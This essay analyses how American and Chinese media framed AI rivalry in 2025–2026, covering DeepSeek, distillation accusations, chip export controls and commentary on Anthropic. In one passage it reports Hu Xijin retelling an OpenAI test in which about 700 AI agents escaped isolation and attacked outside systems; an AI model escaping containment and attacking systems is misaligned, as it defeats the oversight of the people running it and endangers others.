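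The opinion piece's argument is awkward. Its author warned that splitting the world's AI industry would raise costs and slow progress everywhere, but then welcomed the independent system that the split would help China build, comparing it to the space station China developed after being excluded from the international one. If a separate Chinese system would be a success, the split would be less harmful than the opening paragraphs suggest. *China Daily* avoided this problem by focusing on other countries' right to choose.

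Both newspapers presented China as the open alternative. Qi and Yin reported that 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, or about a thousand a year. *China Daily* also cited China's open-source models, which are probably more useful to a poor country than the seminars because anyone can download them. Neither text considered whether joining WAICO might bring obligations.

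In November the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica signed a declaration on supply chain security. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an English-language commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, responded with much the same argument as in August. It also cited an American think tank's finding that many middle-sized powers were joining everything without choosing a side. Fewer than half of Pax Silica's members signed the declaration, since nearly two dozen countries had joined by August. That fits the Chinese prediction that countries would hedge, though governments can have many reasons for not signing.

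### Theft as a smear

Chinese outlets answer the theft story by arguing that the practice is normal and that the accusers have no proof. CGTN made both arguments in November 2025. Its *Innovation or 'theft'?* opened with the idea that stories can be used as weapons, and accused American politicians and some Western media of making claims without evidence and then exaggerating the danger.

CGTN described distillation as routine engineering that does not involve copying source code, and pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Meta all use it to make models cheaper to run. But the American complaint was about using other companies' models without permission, which Google does not need when it trains a small model on the answers of its own large one. CGTN did not discuss whether DeepSeek had broken OpenAI's terms.

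CGTN had a better case on evidence. It quoted OpenAI's January 2025 complaint about companies "attempting to distill" American models, which does not show that any attempt succeeded. It also noted that the White House adviser David Sacks had credited DeepSeek with real innovation and judged China to be some months behind, but had still presented the company as a threat. CGTN listed DeepSeek's own technical work and cited Stanford figures showing that Chinese researchers produced 23.2% of the world's AI papers. This evidence makes it implausible that Chinese AI is only imitation, but it does not establish whether DeepSeek trained a model on OpenAI's answers.

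By August 2026, both the accusations and the replies had become more specific. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model, and Bessent suggested it might face trade restrictions. A Fudan University scholar replied in a Chinese-language *Global Times* op-ed, *警惕个别美企为私利扰动全球AI合作* (2026), whose title warns against individual American companies disrupting global AI cooperation for private gain.

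The scholar pointed out that the United States had published no technical evidence that outsiders could check. The scholar also argued that Anthropic had restored access to its Fable model only on 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out, which left too little time to extract answers, train a model, test it and release it. But the op-ed itself says that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable on 12 June, so customers had been able to use it before then, which weakens the timing argument.

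The op-ed's best argument is that an accusation can confirm itself. A company describes a competitor as a security threat, the government restricts the competitor based on the company's material, and the company then cites the restriction as proof that it was right. The scholar suggested remedies that would be useful even if Moonshot were guilty, including independent tests of distillation claims, a minimum standard of evidence before sanctions, and a requirement that AI companies advising on national security disclose their commercial interests.

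### American laboratories and their safety warnings

The Fudan scholar singled out Anthropic. On 24 July a group including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had published an open letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models too early or too broadly. OpenAI and Google later supported it, but Anthropic did not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never proposed a general ban on open models. The scholar replied that Amodei's other proposals would have much the same effect, because chip controls make training more expensive for Chinese companies, rules against distillation make it harder to learn from existing models, and mandatory testing favours companies that can afford it.

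The op-ed also described how the national security argument had backfired on Anthropic. In June the American government barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers until the end of the month.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei became the main target on 12 September 2026, when he published an essay calling on companies to slow development of the most powerful AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei wanted eventual cooperation with China, but also tighter limits on Chinese access to chips, action against distillation and better protection of American model weights. A *Global Times* editorial called this a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). China's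 foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, according to the Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

Global Times' English-language news article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei's essay mentions China 12 times. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the newspaper that companies have a reason to exaggerate AI's power and danger, because a firm that seems to hold the future of civilisation counts as "strategic infrastructure" and its value rises. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models.

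The *Global Times* was right that the essay was partly aimed at China. Amodei wrote that the measures would slow China's progress and significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. The newspaper's claim about motive is harder to support, because Amodei could believe that both AI and a Chinese lead in it are dangerous even though Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors.

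The paper used harsher language for Chinese readers. The commentary *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), which *Beijing Daily* reposted, blamed an American "tech right" for a Cold War script. It linked the essay to Pax Silica and accused Washington of wanting to shut China out of AI governance. It objected to Amodei's plan but agreed that AI could slip out of human control, which it called a problem for all humanity.

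In *胡锡进：美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了*, a column on the Phoenix news site, former *Global Times* editor Hu Xijin (2026) compared the United States to someone who tries to suffocate China and gets a stitch in the side. He retold the story of an OpenAI test in which about 700 AI agents escaped from isolation and attacked outside systems. Hu concluded that Amodei had run into a problem he could not solve, because AI was developing self-awareness and showing signs of betraying people.

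Hu argued that American AI is an enormous brain without a body. In his account, the United States had spent its money on computing power and neglected electricity, factories and everyday uses, so its AI was clever, isolated and likely to cause trouble. Chinese AI, he wrote, was growing a body as well, with 602 million people using generative AI by the end of 2025. His column presents a risk of the technology as a defect of the American system. Hu offered no evidence that a model becomes safer when it is used in a bank or a power grid, where an AI that gets out of control could do more damage.

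Commercial outlets have also spread hostility to Anthropic. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the response to a blog post by DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. Liu expected AI to match his engineering skills within a year and felt trapped in a race. He also wrote that if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI, it would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The business sites Huxiu and 36Kr covered the post sympathetically, as did the state-owned Yicai, and most online comments supported Liu.

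Zhang attributes much of the distrust to a failure to believe that American AI leaders mean what they say. Political analysts in Beijing look to company accounts and opinion polls to explain these leaders' statements. A Chinese acquaintance who worked close to the AI industry was baffled to hear that Amodei simply wanted democracies to control a decisive technology. This is one person's reaction, but the *Global Times* experts reasoned as Zhang describes, using Anthropic's market position to explain its warnings.

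Popular accounts go further. In July 2026 a post on the Sina portal, 星海情报局's *Claude Code藏木马事件之后，中美在AI领域竞争已经进入了更残酷的新阶段* (2026), accused Anthropic of hiding spyware aimed at Chinese users in Claude Code, its programming tool. It called the company shameless for preaching safety while, it alleged, installing a Trojan on Chinese people's computers. An anonymous post like this is poor evidence about the software, but its portrayal of an American lab closely resembles the *Washington Examiner* article that called Chinese open models a Trojan horse.

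### The November rule on remote use of chips

In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to some Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. In a press release, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

The party press presented the US rule as a new act of aggression. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) consists almost entirely of a statement by China's commerce ministry. The ministry's spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and departing from the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures. The article contains little information about what the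 rule restricted or which companies it would affect.

A commentary on Huxiu was much more informative. In *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (2026), the WeChat account Xinzhi Guanchasuo wrote that the rule applied to data centre clusters above a certain total computing power and gave a 90-day transition. It acknowledged that Chinese companies had rented American chips in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and that this had worked well commercially. American outlets tend to call this a loophole, while the commentary called it a flexible business arrangement.

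The commentary accused Washington of trying to control who uses the chips as well as who buys them, but also blamed the Chinese AI industry for assuming it could always rent enough foreign computing power. The title means China cannot build its AI industry as an overseas customer of Nvidia. The commentary then described the weaknesses of Chinese chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and Nvidia's advantage comes from its software and the connections between chips as much as from the speed of each one. Selling more Chinese chips would therefore achieve little without better software and more reliable clusters.

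The remedy is still techno-nationalist, since its aim is a Chinese supply of computing power that needs no American permission. But it calls for action by Chinese engineers, whereas the ministry's statement calls on Washington to stop. The technology site TMTPost focused on investors. Its article *美国纳管AI算力远程获取* (2026) had a plain headline about the new licence requirement, but it raised the question of what the rule meant for the AI investment cycle.

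### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, a month before the American rule, China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of some models trained on the country's most sensitive data and require licences for other advanced models, AI agents and chip designs.

Chinese outlets used calm language to describe China's proposed export controls on 40 technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) called the draft a "necessary step" for national security and quoted experts who said it would not impede international exchange. *China Daily* ran the headline *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) and wrote of both security and "high-level openness." It also carried a Xinhua report with a blunter headline, *China mulls banning, restricting export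 of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), from the business outlet Yicai, repeated the official position that the revision was routine and aimed at no particular country. Outside China, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) tied the proposal to competition with Washington.

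In October the *Global Times* presented China's export controls as necessary for national security. In November it carried the ministry's complaint that Washington was using national security as a pretext. This resembles Frei's double standard, in which each side approves of its own actions but not of the same actions by the other.

Chinese writers gave reasons for treating the two cases differently. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, explained the draft for Chinese readers in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). It said foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and paid online services, and the draft did not cover technology developers had already published. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the temporary rules without trouble. The account argued that the United States restricts technology according to which country or camp wants it, while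 China looks at the technology and its use.

The Chinese draft does contain exemptions, which make it narrower than the phrase "AI ban" suggests. The contrast over dividing countries into camps is weaker, because Yuyuan Tantian also reported that China would make exports easier when members of WAICO, the organisation it had promoted as an open alternative to American blocs, needed them for joint projects. This preference is much milder than the exclusion in the American draft letter, but it still treats countries differently according to the group they have joined.

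The magazine *South Reviews*, which depends more on the market than the party newspapers do, was franker about strategy. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (the title begins "No running away now"), Rong (2026) wrote that China had entered a phase that put "technological sovereignty" first. Rong traced the policy partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026.

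Rong also worked out which models the proposed limits would affect. The draft would restrict the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten best. The Biden administration used the same 10²⁶ threshold in 2023 to decide which models American developers had to report. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. The exemption for published technology would cover the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

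## How each press told the DeepSeek story in 2025

In early 2025, outlets in both countries spent weeks covering DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company that had released an AI model that seemed to match the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. Both presses had the same facts, so their accounts differ mostly in which facts they selected and emphasized.

### What happened in January 2025

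Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 as a side project. In December 2024 DeepSeek released a general-purpose model called V3 and, according to The Wire China's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), reported training it for just $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in written steps before answering. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* rates the two models as equal to OpenAI's equivalents at a small fraction of the price.

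A week later, on Monday 27 January, investors sold American technology shares. Nvidia, the main supplier of chips for AI, lost 17% of its value, or close to $600 billion. It was the biggest one-day loss for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day.

The $5.6 million figure was for V3, not R1, and covered only the final training run. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips spent on that run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and its technical report said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure had been public for a month when Nvidia's shares fell, so investors were probably reacting in part to the sudden attention.

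### The American account

Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, reported for *Fortune* a comparison that others repeated. Andreessen, a Silicon Valley investor, was referring to the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, which convinced many Americans that their country was falling behind. Reuters used the phrase in a headline about the share sales, according to a list of that week's China coverage kept by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, soon repeated it there and called DeepSeek a wake-up call. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought the episode was in some ways a bigger deal than Sputnik, because few people in 1957 had believed that the Soviet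 economy as a whole was more advanced than America's.

Comparing R1 to Sputnik implies that America had been complacent and should now spend and compete, as it did in the space race. But unlike Sputnik, R1 was something any American engineer could download and build on.

In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rejected the label but offered "a new chapter in the AI race" instead. It also suspected that the Chinese government had orchestrated the release of three other models at about the same time. Those releases came just before the Lunar New Year, however, and the companies could have chosen that timing themselves to publish before the long holiday.

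Even critics of the hype were suspicious of the timing. An Australian academic warned in Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* that metaphors such as Sputnik can mislead readers, but also wondered whether DeepSeek had timed its announcement to follow President Trump's $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Trump announced that plan on 21 January, the day after DeepSeek released R1.

Doubts about the cost followed quickly. In *DeepSeek*, the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, cited estimates from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that put DeepSeek's hardware spending at well over $500 million, its total investment at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the equipment at $944 million. These estimates cover the company's whole history, while DeepSeek's figure covers one training run, so they don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the two totals could easily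 have concluded that the company had lied.

Stories about data mixed what researchers had found with what politicians suspected. In February 2025 security researchers reported that DeepSeek's login page contained hidden code with links to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the United States had barred from operating in the country. Fortune (2025) wrote that the code "could" send some login information to the company. ABC News added that, according to the researchers, the site gave each visitor a digital fingerprint that could track them across the web. It reported that experts could not know what DeepSeek was actually sending, but it also quoted Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, who said that the Communist Party "absolutely" intended to collect Americans' data. The researchers had not shown that any data had gone to China Mobile. The basic worry did not depend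 on their work, since DeepSeek's own privacy policy stated that it kept users' data on servers in China.

Censorship was a simpler story because any reporter could test for it by typing a question. In a headline on the Hoover list, *The New York Times* described the chatbot as dealing "Awkwardly" with China's censors. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the chatbot gave "propaganda answers" to sensitive questions, citing the AI security firm Promptfoo, which had also found the restrictions in the downloadable model. By contrast, B.R. Deepak, an Indian professor of Chinese studies, reported in The Sunday Guardian's *What Chinese media and experts are saying on AI disruptor DeepSeek* that the model gave open answers about the "Tiananmen Square Massacre". Both reports may be right, since a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and with any filter the company running it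 has added.

Other outlets focused on the company's connections. The Washington Examiner's *China's AI 'myth'* (2025) was an exclusive on a think tank's report of "extensive" financial and political ties between DeepSeek and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In April the House Select Committee on the CCP called the app a "profound threat" and said it sent data to China, censored answers and appeared to be built on stolen American technology. The Washington Times opened its story with the committee's accusation that DeepSeek was stealing Americans' personal data. By then the coverage had moved from the Sputnik comparison, which implied that America had to improve, to alleged crimes from which America had to protect itself.

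### What DeepSeek meant for chip controls

American commentators disagreed most about export controls. Bloomberg's editorial *DeepSeek’s AI Triumph Shouldn’t Deep-Six Chip Curbs* (2025) praised the models but said they were no reason to lift the controls. Brookings (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently. The Wire China's article called for smarter controls, arguing that computing power would still decide the long-term contest.

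Rush Doshi, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, sorted the arguments into two camps in the council's *DeepSeek* (2025). "Downplayers" believed DeepSeek had a hidden supply of advanced chips that it could not admit to, so chip export controls still mattered. "Hypers" believed it had got around the controls through innovation, by obtaining chips anyway, or both, so the controls were a mistake. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken them and suggested that the full facts might justify strengthening them.

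DeepSeek is a poor test of the export controls, whichever camp is right. According to the Stanford centre, Liang began collecting thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021, before the controls started in October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules and could legally sell to China until the United States tightened them in October 2023. The House committee was therefore correct that DeepSeek used chips Nvidia could no longer sell to China without a licence, but that does not mean DeepSeek bought them illegally. Because DeepSeek stocked up early, its results are weak evidence of how the controls affect companies that did not, or of how they will affect DeepSeek once its chips are out of date.

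### The Chinese account

Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025) quotes a military commentator, Chen Xi, who wrote on WeChat that American containment had "completely failed". It compares the mood in China to that of 2023, when Huawei released an advanced phone despite American sanctions and the *Global Times* declared the sanctions a failure.

Global Times made the argument again in a 5 February editorial, *DeepSeek proves ‘small yard, high fence’ cannot hinder innovation* (2025). The editorial said that restrictions had driven Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods, and it quoted the American economist Tyler Cowen on the "unintended secondary consequences" of the chip ban. Brookings makes the same argument more cautiously, using the word "may". The editorial did not mention that DeepSeek had bought chips before the ban and still relied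 on Nvidia.

Xinhua treated the low cost of training V3 as DeepSeek's main achievement. According to Deepak, the agency reported that V3 had cost $5.576 million to train and OpenAI's GPT-4o $100 million, and based on those figures it claimed that V3 had cost one-eighteenth as much. American outlets often questioned the V3 figure. The Paper, a Shanghai news site, reported that R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1 on an American mathematics exam by 79.8% to 79.2%, a difference of less than one question.

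National pride in DeepSeek reached people who do not usually follow AI. A column on Caixin Global (2025), Caixin's English site, noted that over the Spring Festival holiday more people searched Baidu, China's main search engine, for DeepSeek than for holiday films or the travel rush. Pro-China accounts abroad also spread the celebration, according to the network analysis firm Graphika. But some officials wanted less celebration. In an essay, the media office of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, told readers to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism", though it also assured them that China could do whatever others could do, and do it better.

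Chinese writers also presented DeepSeek's decision to publish its models as a gift to the world. In the commentary *DeepSeek and Chinese model*, Xin (2025), a regular contributor to Xinhua, described an open-source ethos and concluded that the AI race "doesn't have to be a zero-sum game". This is partly true, since anyone can use the models for free. Giving them away also suits a latecomer that needs users. The Chinese technology site All Weather TMT recognised this when it wrote that whoever secured the most developers would have the upper hand in the next AI boom.

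Some writing for Chinese readers was hard to reconcile with the portrayal of DeepSeek as a gift. Xu Bingjun, a research fellow at a Xinhua think tank, listed six ways DeepSeek could help armed forces, including strategic deterrence and autonomous combat. He predicted that it could "disrupt existing military balances", which American reporters could have cited as evidence of a threat.

*China Daily*'s *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor* (Zhou, 2025) rejected the Sputnik comparison by quoting the chatbot's own opinion. The answer advised people to stay calm and ranked the inclusive nature of the technology above "narratives of mere competition". Zhou conceded that this was not the company's official position but gave it symbolic weight as a synthesis of what people were writing online. That interpretation is generous, since the model must follow Chinese content rules and its answer was one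 the newspaper's own editorials would have given.

### The *People's Daily* at home and in Italian

In *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other*, Lupano (2025) tested whether the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper told the story differently to Chinese and foreign readers. Lupano searched for "DeepSeek" on its Chinese website, Renmin Wang, and in its Italian edition, *Quotidiano del Popolo*, over two months in early 2025.

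| | Chinese website | Italian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 27 | 15 |
| Genre | Commentaries only | Commentaries and news reports |
| Length | About 65,000 characters, or at least 30,000 words | About 5,200 words |
| Earliest text | 6 February | 31 January |

Lupano used software to find terms that appeared more often in the Chinese texts than in a large general collection of Chinese web pages, then read the passages around them closely. The terms fell into three groups: private companies, China as a strong country, and China as a cooperative partner.

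The Chinese commentaries said little about DeepSeek itself and hardly mentioned Liang. Only the earliest of the 27 discussed the company's technology and staff at length. Others listed it among the "six little dragons" of Hangzhou, a group of young technology companies that also includes a robot maker and a video game studio. They treated the group's success as proof of what the Chinese people could do under the Party's guidance. The commentaries urged private companies to serve national goals and share their wealth. Many echoed themes from a meeting on 17 February between Xi Jinping and technology leaders including Liang and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, whose public return after years out of favour also made news.

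The same commentaries were modest about China's position, calling it a "major country" in the present and keeping *qiangguo*, "strong country" or "powerhouse", for the future. One denied that China was competing for "so-called 'global scientific and technological dominance'". Lupano reads this as a way to play down China's ambitions and to justify the Party's continued rule, since the great goal always lies ahead. The commentaries were not modest about China's relations with poorer countries, in which they cast China as promoting, helping and enabling, and the other countries as recipients.

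The Italian texts were more dramatic. They described a sharp fall on the American stock market, alarm bells for American industry and a blow to its "invincibility", which Lupano classes as a war metaphor. They also quoted foreign admirers more often and presented Nvidia's decision to offer DeepSeek's models on its platform as an admission of DeepSeek's strength. Lupano concludes that official media are more measured at home than abroad, and contrasts the Italian war metaphors with the Chinese commentaries, which avoid open confrontation.

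That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Lupano had planned to compare only commentaries but added Italian news reports because there were too few opinion pieces. A news report about a falling market naturally contains words like "sharp decline". The "invincibility" passage dates from 31 January, four days after the crash, and attributes the judgement to analysts. The Chinese commentaries came later, many after Xi's meeting. Chinese news reports from the last week of January would have made a fairer comparison and might have sounded much like the Italian ones.

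The search method may also explain part of the finding about the company. The sample included any commentary that contained the word "DeepSeek", even articles on private business or national modernisation that mentioned it in passing. Such articles would naturally present the company as one example among several.

The home edition's commentaries used the phrase "small yard, high walls" to criticize both Washington and American companies, such as OpenAI, that keep their models closed. One celebrated China's ability to "break through high walls and barriers" and asked whether it was better to innovate or to spend one's energy suppressing opponents. The difference Lupano found may therefore be one of degree, since the home edition avoided boasting about damage to America but still accused it of obstruction.

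### Why many passages can still be little evidence

Fifteen or 27 texts are few, and splitting each article into passages and coding every passage as positive, negative or neutral adds less evidence than it seems to. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 15 Chinese and 15 Western articles about DeepSeek yield 40 passages each, or 1,200 in all. The Chinese passages are 20% positive and 15% negative, and the Western passages are 10% positive and 25% negative.

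Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, would be about 0.17 for the link between an outlet's origin and its tone. That is a small association, and a reader judging by the tone of a single passage would do little better than chance at telling which side published it.

The number of passages still makes the result look solid. For a comparison of two groups, Cramér's V is the square root of χ²/n, where χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected by chance and n is the number of passages. The invented figures give a χ² of 35, and with three categories of tone, anything above 6 is statistically significant by the usual test.

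But that test assumes that each passage is separate evidence, and here 40 passages come from each article, so one angry editorial produces many angry passages. The standard correction divides χ² by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passages per article and ρ is how strongly passages from the same article resemble each other, with 0 meaning no more than passages from different articles. With m = 40, the result is no longer significant once ρ exceeds about 0.12, a modest level for articles written by one person with one opinion.

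With only 15 articles on each side, a different choice of three or four could also change the percentages noticeably.

### What American coverage missed

In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* interviewed Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World. Zhou thought American reporting relied on a stereotype that every Chinese business, and even every individual, acts to compete with America.

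Zhou had looked at what DeepSeek's researchers posted on X after the release. They were proud and discussed technical problems with researchers at American companies. Zhou thought they were sharing a scientific result with their peers, and one source told Zhou that young people in China "were inspired by new technology developments such as OpenAI". Chinese companies mostly wanted to escape the technology war because they hoped to sell to Americans and faced fierce competition at home. Zhou argued that reporters should not begin with politics, but did not claim that it was irrelevant.

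Part of the problem was access. Foreign outlets struggle to get journalists' visas for China, and Chinese citizens usually cannot work there as foreign correspondents, so most reporters, Zhou included, cover the industry from abroad by telephone and social media. Chinese executives avoid attention and fear that an English-language outlet will turn whatever they say into a story about the United States and China. That leaves reporters with officials, investors and think tanks, who are happy to talk about the two countries.

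Zhou's account may underestimate nationalism in the industry, because researchers who post in English on X are a select group with reasons to seem friendly to American colleagues. But American outlets did pay little attention to the researchers' own motives, as Zhou notes, and so did the *People's Daily* commentaries. The American coverage presented DeepSeek's staff as agents of Chinese competition, while the commentaries presented them as evidence of Chinese national strength.

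### Did the template hold?

A year after R1's release, the American technology commentator Siegler (2026) called it a "Sputnik Moment" that had sputtered, because the expected collapse of the expensive American laboratories had not happened. In *DeepSought*, Siegler still thought R1 had been something of a wake-up call.

American worries about censorship also mattered less than many had expected. Before R1, the economist Xu Chenggang had predicted that censorship would keep Chinese models from approaching ChatGPT's level. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, from March 2026, describes how R1 upset that expectation and, as its title says, censorship did not deter adoption afterwards. In June, Hale (2026) reported in TechRadar's *Many US tech firms are turning to China's DeepSeek* that American companies were choosing DeepSeek because American AI had become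 expensive, and that American developers could learn from it. DeepSeek's low price had aroused suspicion in 2025, but by then it was an ordinary reason to buy.

The alarm returned when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Axios announced that the American lead had gone. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, described American policy as at a crossroads in a global race. Some journalists had grown tired of the recurring alarm. In TechCrunch's *Making sense of the panic over Chinese AI* (2026), the hosts of a technology podcast suggested that some of the most excited people should "touch grass", meaning go outside, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly been lobbying Washington about open Chinese models. In November, Liu and Widder looked back at 2025 to ask how real the race was.

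Chinese outlets began using "DeepSeek moment" for later Chinese AI advances. Global Times' *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead* (2026) applied the term in June to GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu that ranked second in the world on a public coding test and cost about a sixth as much as comparable American models. The article repeated, almost unchanged, the 2025 argument that restrictions lead to efficiency. Global Times also asked whether Washington would build walls or learn, and said the term borrows the logic of the Sputnik moment.

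Two weeks later, People's Daily Online, which had reposted the article, published a piece rejecting that logic. *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) blamed the comparison on Western analysts with a "Cold War mentality" and traced DeepSeek's openness to thousands of years of Chinese thought about harmony and shared benefit. McInerney criticised American commentary for this kind of argument from ancient culture, though here China is presented as the generous civilisation. The argument does not explain why other Chinese companies, which share the same heritage, keep some of their models closed.

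In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. Global Times responded with *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026), an editorial that could almost have appeared in February 2025. It still gave the cost as "roughly $6 million", but now for an "R1-class model". As evidence that DeepSeek had outpaced American rivals, it cited a web development ranking, the same kind of narrow test behind Axios's claim about Kimi. The editorial mocked the department for relying on "may" and "might" and stated that nobody had ever found DeepSeek to pose the risks in the notice. It did not mention that DeepSeek itself said in 2025 that it stored users' data in China.

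The closing paragraph called on the two countries to "manage risks and share the benefits" through the AI dialogue that their leaders had set up. The February 2025 editorial had also ended with an offer of joint work on ethical standards, data and cyberattacks. Both offers followed long accounts of American failure.

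## How closely the two portrayals match in comparative studies

DeepSeek was a single story, and a comparison of headlines about it depends on who picks them. Researchers have also compared American and Chinese newspapers more systematically, some by reading a few hundred articles closely and others by using software to sort thousands. Few of them were looking for a mirror image in Bronfenbrenner's sense, but their results help show whether the two presses make the same accusations, whether each presents its own country as the defender, and whether the accusations carry similar weight.

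### Matching accusations

*Pride and Patriotism* (Guo, Wang and Xia, 2026) finds the closest match between the two portrayals. It examines how *The New York Times* and *China Daily* covered the technological conflict between the two countries and concludes that both papers' accounts were "strikingly political". Guo and colleagues argue that opinion writers tried to hide this by turning to technology's role in moral and social progress. The frames ranged "from threat to theft", and they describe the process as mutual, with both papers moving away from global technological development and towards a de-globalisation that shuts others out.

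The study is qualitative, so it can show that a frame appears but not how often. Its list of frames, which runs from threat to theft, could describe the two newspapers jointly even if nearly all the theft stories came from one of them. In AI coverage, accusations of theft do come mostly from American outlets and are directed at Chinese laboratories. Chinese outlets would find it hard to make the same accusation against American laboratories, because the best-known Chinese models are open-weight and anyone may download them.

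Other accusations match better. Writers on both sides accuse the other country of seeking domination, and both the *Washington Examiner* article and the Sina post about Anthropic used the image of a Trojan horse. Anyone looking for such pairs can easily find them, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A 'New Arms Race'?*, used a much larger sample and found less of a match. They analysed how 3,055 texts from *The Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post* portrayed the competition between the United States and China for leadership in AI. They combined manual coding with a dictionary method, in which software searches for words the researchers chose as signs of a frame, and a program that recognises the names of people, places and organisations. Both papers portrayed AI as versatile and full of potential, but differed over risks and conflicts.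 The American paper seemed more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence.

If the two portrayals mirrored each other exactly, each newspaper would praise its own country's AI and condemn the other's. A newspaper that is more critical of AI in general does not fit this pattern, and it may criticize Google and Facebook as much as Chinese companies.

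The dictionary method also has trouble identifying blame, because it treats a writer who warns of a "China threat" the same as one who mocks the phrase. Nguyen and Hekman published in March 2022, before ChatGPT and the broad chip controls, so their study could not cover the disputes now common in both countries' news. The *South China Morning Post*'s emphasis on growth might reflect its owner Alibaba's stake in AI, but ownership alone probably does not explain the difference, since Jeff Bezos, who owned *The Washington Post*, founded Amazon, which also sells AI services.

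### Each country as the defender

Both presses portray their own country as under attack, as the two sides did in the Cold War, but they describe different attacks. American outlets portray the United States as having a lead it must protect from thieves and smugglers, while Chinese outlets portray China as catching up despite others' attempts to stop it or damage its reputation.

The Chinese complaint is partly about journalism. A 2025 Global Times column, *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative*, compared American fear of China to a drama that had been running since the Cold War, with the threat of Chinese AI as its latest instalment. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, People’s Daily Online published *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility*, which said the two leaders had agreed during the visit to begin a government dialogue on AI.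 The article accused some American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry despite that agreement.

Frei found that Soviet and American documents both accused the other side of distorting their country's image, among other charges. American writers accuse Beijing of propaganda, but they mostly mean what China tells its own citizens and what its chatbots say about Tiananmen. They seem much less troubled by what the *People's Daily* says about OpenAI. This would fit Frei's suggestion that the Cold War rivals paid each other unequal attention, except that here the Chinese press would be the more attentive one.

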